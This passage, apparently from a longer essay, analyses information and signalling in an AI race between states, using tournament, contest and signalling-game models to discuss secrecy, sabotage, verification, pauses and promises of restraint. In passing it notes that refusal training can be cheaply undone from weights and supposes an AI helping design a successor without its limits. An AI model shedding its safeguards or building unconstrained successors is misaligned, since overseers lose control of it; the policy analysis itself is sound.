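Gürtler, Münster and Nieken's *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage* (2013) reports the two-round experiment described earlier, in which hiding the standings made people work harder.

Suppose three workers compete and each can damage one rival. If everyone knows who is ahead, the other two attack the leader. If nobody knows, each picks a target at random, so every worker, including the leader, can expect one attack on average.

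An employer wants the extra effort this produces. In AI, extra effort may mean a faster race with fewer precautions, so a policy that works in an office could make matters worse.

When there are only two contestants, secrecy also can't divert attacks to someone else, but it can still make the laggard unsure whether an attack is worthwhile. In the earlier illustration, an attack that sets the leader back 20 weeks raises the laggard's chance of winning by 68 percentage points if the lead is 10 weeks, but by only two points if it is 40. A laggard that thinks the two leads are equally likely expects to gain 35 points from attacking. Secrecy therefore protects a leader that is 10 weeks ahead but endangers one that is 40 weeks ahead, which would be safer if its rival knew the race was lost. The opposite may be true if the rival fears subjugation, since the longer lead frightens it more.

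Silence can also reveal a lead. In a model by Gürtler and Harbring, an employer who can't commit to a policy in advance reveals the standings only if they are fairly close, so workers who hear nothing can infer that someone is well ahead. A developer that publishes its results while the race is close and then stops would invite the same inference.

A contestant won't readily show its lead on its own. Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2015), in *Information Sharing in Contests*, find that a firm deciding by itself always does better to keep its information private. If the prize is worth a different amount to each firm and those amounts are unrelated, the firms may still agree to share, and they then put in less effort on average. A less intense AI race would probably be safer, which is an argument for agreed openness. But the firms in this model reveal how much they value winning, not how far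 ahead they are, and they can't sabotage each other.

### How knowledge of a rival changes precautions

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing each other's capabilities made competing teams more dangerous. Their model assumes that even the smallest advantage decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states again trade precautions against performance, but a state with a performance advantage of d now wins with probability

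1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

The number m, which they call decisiveness, measures how reliably an advantage leads to victory. If complete precautions would delay a project by 12 months, an advantage of three months (d = 0.25) has these effects:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that the state three months ahead wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 6 | 82% |
| 20 | 99% |

When luck matters a great deal, a state gains little by dropping precautions, so both sides stay fairly careful. The risk of disaster generally rises as luck matters less.

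When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are nearly level drop their precautions. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, the first effect is stronger when m is below 6, so public knowledge is safer than each state knowing only its own capability. When m is above 6, public knowledge is more dangerous.

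It isn't clear which side of that line AI is on. The leading AI company changes often, which suggests that small leads between companies decide little. But a lead can become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States was working in secret and could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take. If AI follows the same course, openness would be most useful early in its development and most dangerous near the end.

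The model leaves out attacks, so it says something about how careful the two sides will be but not about whether one will strike. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate it with four historical cases:

| | Rivals close together | One side far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |
| Capabilities secret | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |

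South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Because it kept them secret, its rivals did not start programmes in response. The Soviet Union, by contrast, launched its first satellite in full view in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own within four months. The cases were chosen to fit the model, so they show how it might work more than they test it.

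### Leaders that did not know they were ahead

The missile race also illustrates a serious objection to secrecy. If nobody knows who is ahead, the leader can't know that it has time to slow down.

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to America's 40, so it had been racing to catch up with a country that was behind. Americans made a similar mistake about Germany during the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

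Knowing about its lead makes it possible for a leader to slow down safely, but doesn't guarantee that it will. After the United States discovered its advantage in missiles, it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

Leading Chinese companies publish many of their models, so American evaluators can measure them, while American companies can keep their best models private. The United States can therefore know roughly where it stands without showing China the full size of its lead. This works only as long as Chinese companies keep publishing. American secrecy also leaves China unsure how far behind it is, and in Debs and Monteiro's model a rival that can't see a programme sometimes attacks without proof. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress also makes an agreed slowdown harder to maintain.

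### Watching for a sprint

For threats of sabotage to work, a rival needs more than a rough idea of who is ahead. It has to recognise a bid for dominance in time to stop it, without mistaking ordinary work for one. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither the United States nor China can do this reliably. He gives four reasons.

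States can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and use of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed far less computing power than its American competitors. A breakthrough might also come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret it. The work is spread over many laboratories, with at least a dozen developing frontier models in the United States alone. Spying can itself cause a crisis, because a spy monitoring a project looks much like one stealing it. Each side also has a reason to spread false information that understates its progress.

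Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistakenly conclude that it was racing to build superintelligence, or that they might miss a new design that put China out of reach.

False alarms could be common even if a rival has good intelligence. Suppose five in every 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and the rival's analysts flag 80% of these but also 10% of the harmless projects. They would flag four real bids and nine or ten harmless projects, so about 70% of their alarms would be false. If inspections cut the share of harmless projects flagged from 10% to 1%, only about 19% of alarms would be false, though the analysts would still miss one real bid in five.

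Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race to superintelligence for this danger and for the risk of premature attacks in general. But the number of mistaken attacks also depends on how willing states are to act before inspections improve.

Hardening and refused inspections are also a less reliable sign of hostile intentions than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. A developer may refuse inspections because it fears theft, and a leader might harden its data centres to protect a pause. Rivals could mistake either for preparation for a sprint.

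### What inspectors can check

Better verification would help with most of these problems. Government testers can already measure released models, as they did with Kimi K3, but judging what a developer has not released is much harder. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), inspectors would have to establish that the AI systems they know about can't or won't help to threaten other countries, and that there are no other highly capable systems.

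Testing a known system once is not enough. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so inspectors would need to know that nobody had changed the model since they tested it. The developer may also withhold details that would help a competitor. To rule out unknown systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across a whole country, which would be far more intrusive than visiting a few data centres.

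In February 2026 Patell and Guest described the necessary technology as "relatively nascent". One idea is to build devices into AI chips to enforce agreed limits, but its developers estimated in 2025 that this might take several years. Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about checking where chips are and having AI help inspect data centres, though they too call the evidence preliminary. For now, a government with no secret project would struggle to prove that it had none.

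### Why an aggressive leader can copy a restrained one

Intentions are even harder to verify, because inspectors cannot see them. Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, and Guest, of IAPS, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They call this strategy "restraint".

They analyse it with a signalling game. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It sends a signal, such as a public promise, and the rival has to infer the leader's type from it before deciding whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains dominance and decides whether to use it.

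In the following version, the numbers are invented. An attack costs each side 30, and subjugation would cost the rival 100.

| Outcome | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rival attacks | −30 | −30 |
| Leader uses its dominance | 60 if aggressive, 0 if restrained | −100 |
| Leader holds back | 0 | 0 |

The rival attacks if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the leader is aggressive. Suppose it puts the chance at 50%. It would then lose 50 on average by waiting and only 30 by attacking.

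A restrained leader would like to prove that it is restrained. But if a promise of restraint prevented an attack, an aggressive leader would make the same promise and break it after gaining dominance, earning 60 instead of losing 30. The rival therefore cannot tell from the promise which kind of leader it faces.

Requiring a larger sacrifice to send the signal doesn't help if the leader loses the same amount whatever it does later. A restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 30 to avoid an attack. An aggressive one would accept up to 90, because it avoids the same loss and also gains 60 from dominance. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive leader from signaling would be far more than the restrained leader would accept.

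A promise can work if breaking it carries a penalty. Strategists call this tying one's hands. The penalty must be at least as large as the gain from dominance, which is 60 in the example. With a penalty of only 20, an aggressive leader would still gain 40 by breaking its promise. If the penalty is large enough, both kinds of leader hold back, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind it faces.

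Patell and Guest find one exception in which the two kinds of leader behave differently. An aggressive leader might be so afraid of losing its advantage later that it would rather fight now than leave its dominance unused. If the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint is also large enough, such a leader won't make one, so a leader that does must be restrained.

### Penalties that survive dominance

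A large enough penalty for breaking a promise is hard to find. A government that breaks a public promise normally loses the trust of voters and other countries. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated all the others would have little need for their trust. A financial penalty might also fail, because a sum that is enormous today might be trivial to a country that advanced AI had made far richer.

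A leader could create a more concrete penalty by placing assets with a third party that returns them only if the leader keeps its promise. Computing power may be the most practical asset. The United States could put many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This resembles the foreign data centres in Plan A. An aggressive leader might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack the host at the same time as its main victim.

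Other measures would make dominance harder to use. A leader could build weapons that work only after an enemy attack, or only outside a rival's territory. Developers could train their AI to refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. Such guarantees would be very reassuring if they worked, but nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably. The AI might also invent something useful for conquest while doing ordinary science, or help design a successor without the same limits.

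Smaller steps are available now. Congress could tighten its control over the use of force and covert action, and the president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Some steps could backfire. For instance, a new rule on AI-designed weapons might lead rivals to think the United States was close to having them. The government would also have to consider what companies do, since Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, as evidence of American state power.

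A promise can also fail because the people in charge change. The rival in the example attacks if there is more than a 30% chance that a restrained leader will become aggressive before it gains dominance, unless the penalty is large enough to bind the new leader too. With a 10% chance of such a change each year, the total chance is 27% after three years and 34% after four, so a promise that prevents an attack in a short race may not prevent one in a longer race.

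### How doubt makes reassurance easier

In the game, the leader is certain to gain dominance unless its rival attacks. Real governments would be much less certain. They might doubt that AI can provide dominance at all, or that the United States will gain it first.

Suppose the rival puts the chance that dominance is possible at 80%, the chance that the leader achieves it at 90%, and the chance that the leader is aggressive at 50%. Multiplying these gives a 36% chance of subjugation, slightly more than the 30% at which the rival attacks. To prevent the attack, the leader only has to lower the rival's estimate that it is aggressive from 50% to below about 42%. If dominance were certain, the leader would have to lower that estimate to 30%.

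A penalty too small to restrain every aggressive leader can therefore still prevent an attack. Suppose the rival thinks that one in five aggressive leaders would gain less than 20 from dominance. A penalty of 20 would restrain these leaders and lower the chance that the leader is dangerous from 50% to 40%. That is enough to prevent an attack if the rival doubts that the leader will gain dominance, but not if the rival is certain of it.

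The rival may also doubt that its attack would work. If the attack has only a 50% chance of success, and the leader's dominance is otherwise certain, the rival attacks only if it thinks the leader is more than 60% likely to be aggressive. Patell and Guest therefore consider restraint much more promising under realistic uncertainty than in their basic game. I find this convincing, but it also means that reassurance gets harder as the leader approaches dominance, when it would most need to reassure its rival.

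### Whether a pause is a believable signal

A pause alone is weak evidence that the leader means no harm, even though it gives up part of its lead. The leader loses that time whatever it does afterwards, and an aggressive leader that expected an attack would accept a delay of a few months to reach dominance safely.

A pause can still reassure a rival by giving it a better chance of catching up. In the example with doubts, suppose a long pause lowers the leader's chance of achieving dominance from 90% to 70%. The chance of subjugation then falls from 36% to 28%, so the rival no longer attacks, even though it trusts the leader no more than before. If a short pause lowered the leader's chance only to 85%, the chance of subjugation would be 34% and the rival would still attack.

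This is a problem for a leader that wants to use its lead for safety and still finish first, because the pause that best protects its position is also the one that reassures its rival least.

A pause is also easy to reverse, since the leader could resume within days. The leader might learn enough during the pause to move faster afterwards. The longer the pause, the more likely a change of government becomes, which weakens any promise the leader made when it paused.

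The rival may not believe that the leader has paused. A developer that stops releasing models could be studying their safety or training a better one in secret. Heat from a data centre might show that its chips were in use, but safety research needs them too. Each side also has a reason to understate its progress, so announcing a pause would be weak evidence of one.

Letting inspectors see what the leader's chips were doing would make a pause far more believable, but could reveal secrets that would help the rival catch up. The leader could reduce that risk by admitting inspectors from a third country, if both sides trusted them. It could also make the pause harder to reverse by moving some of its chips abroad until the pause ended. Either step would show restraint more convincingly than the months lost to the pause alone.
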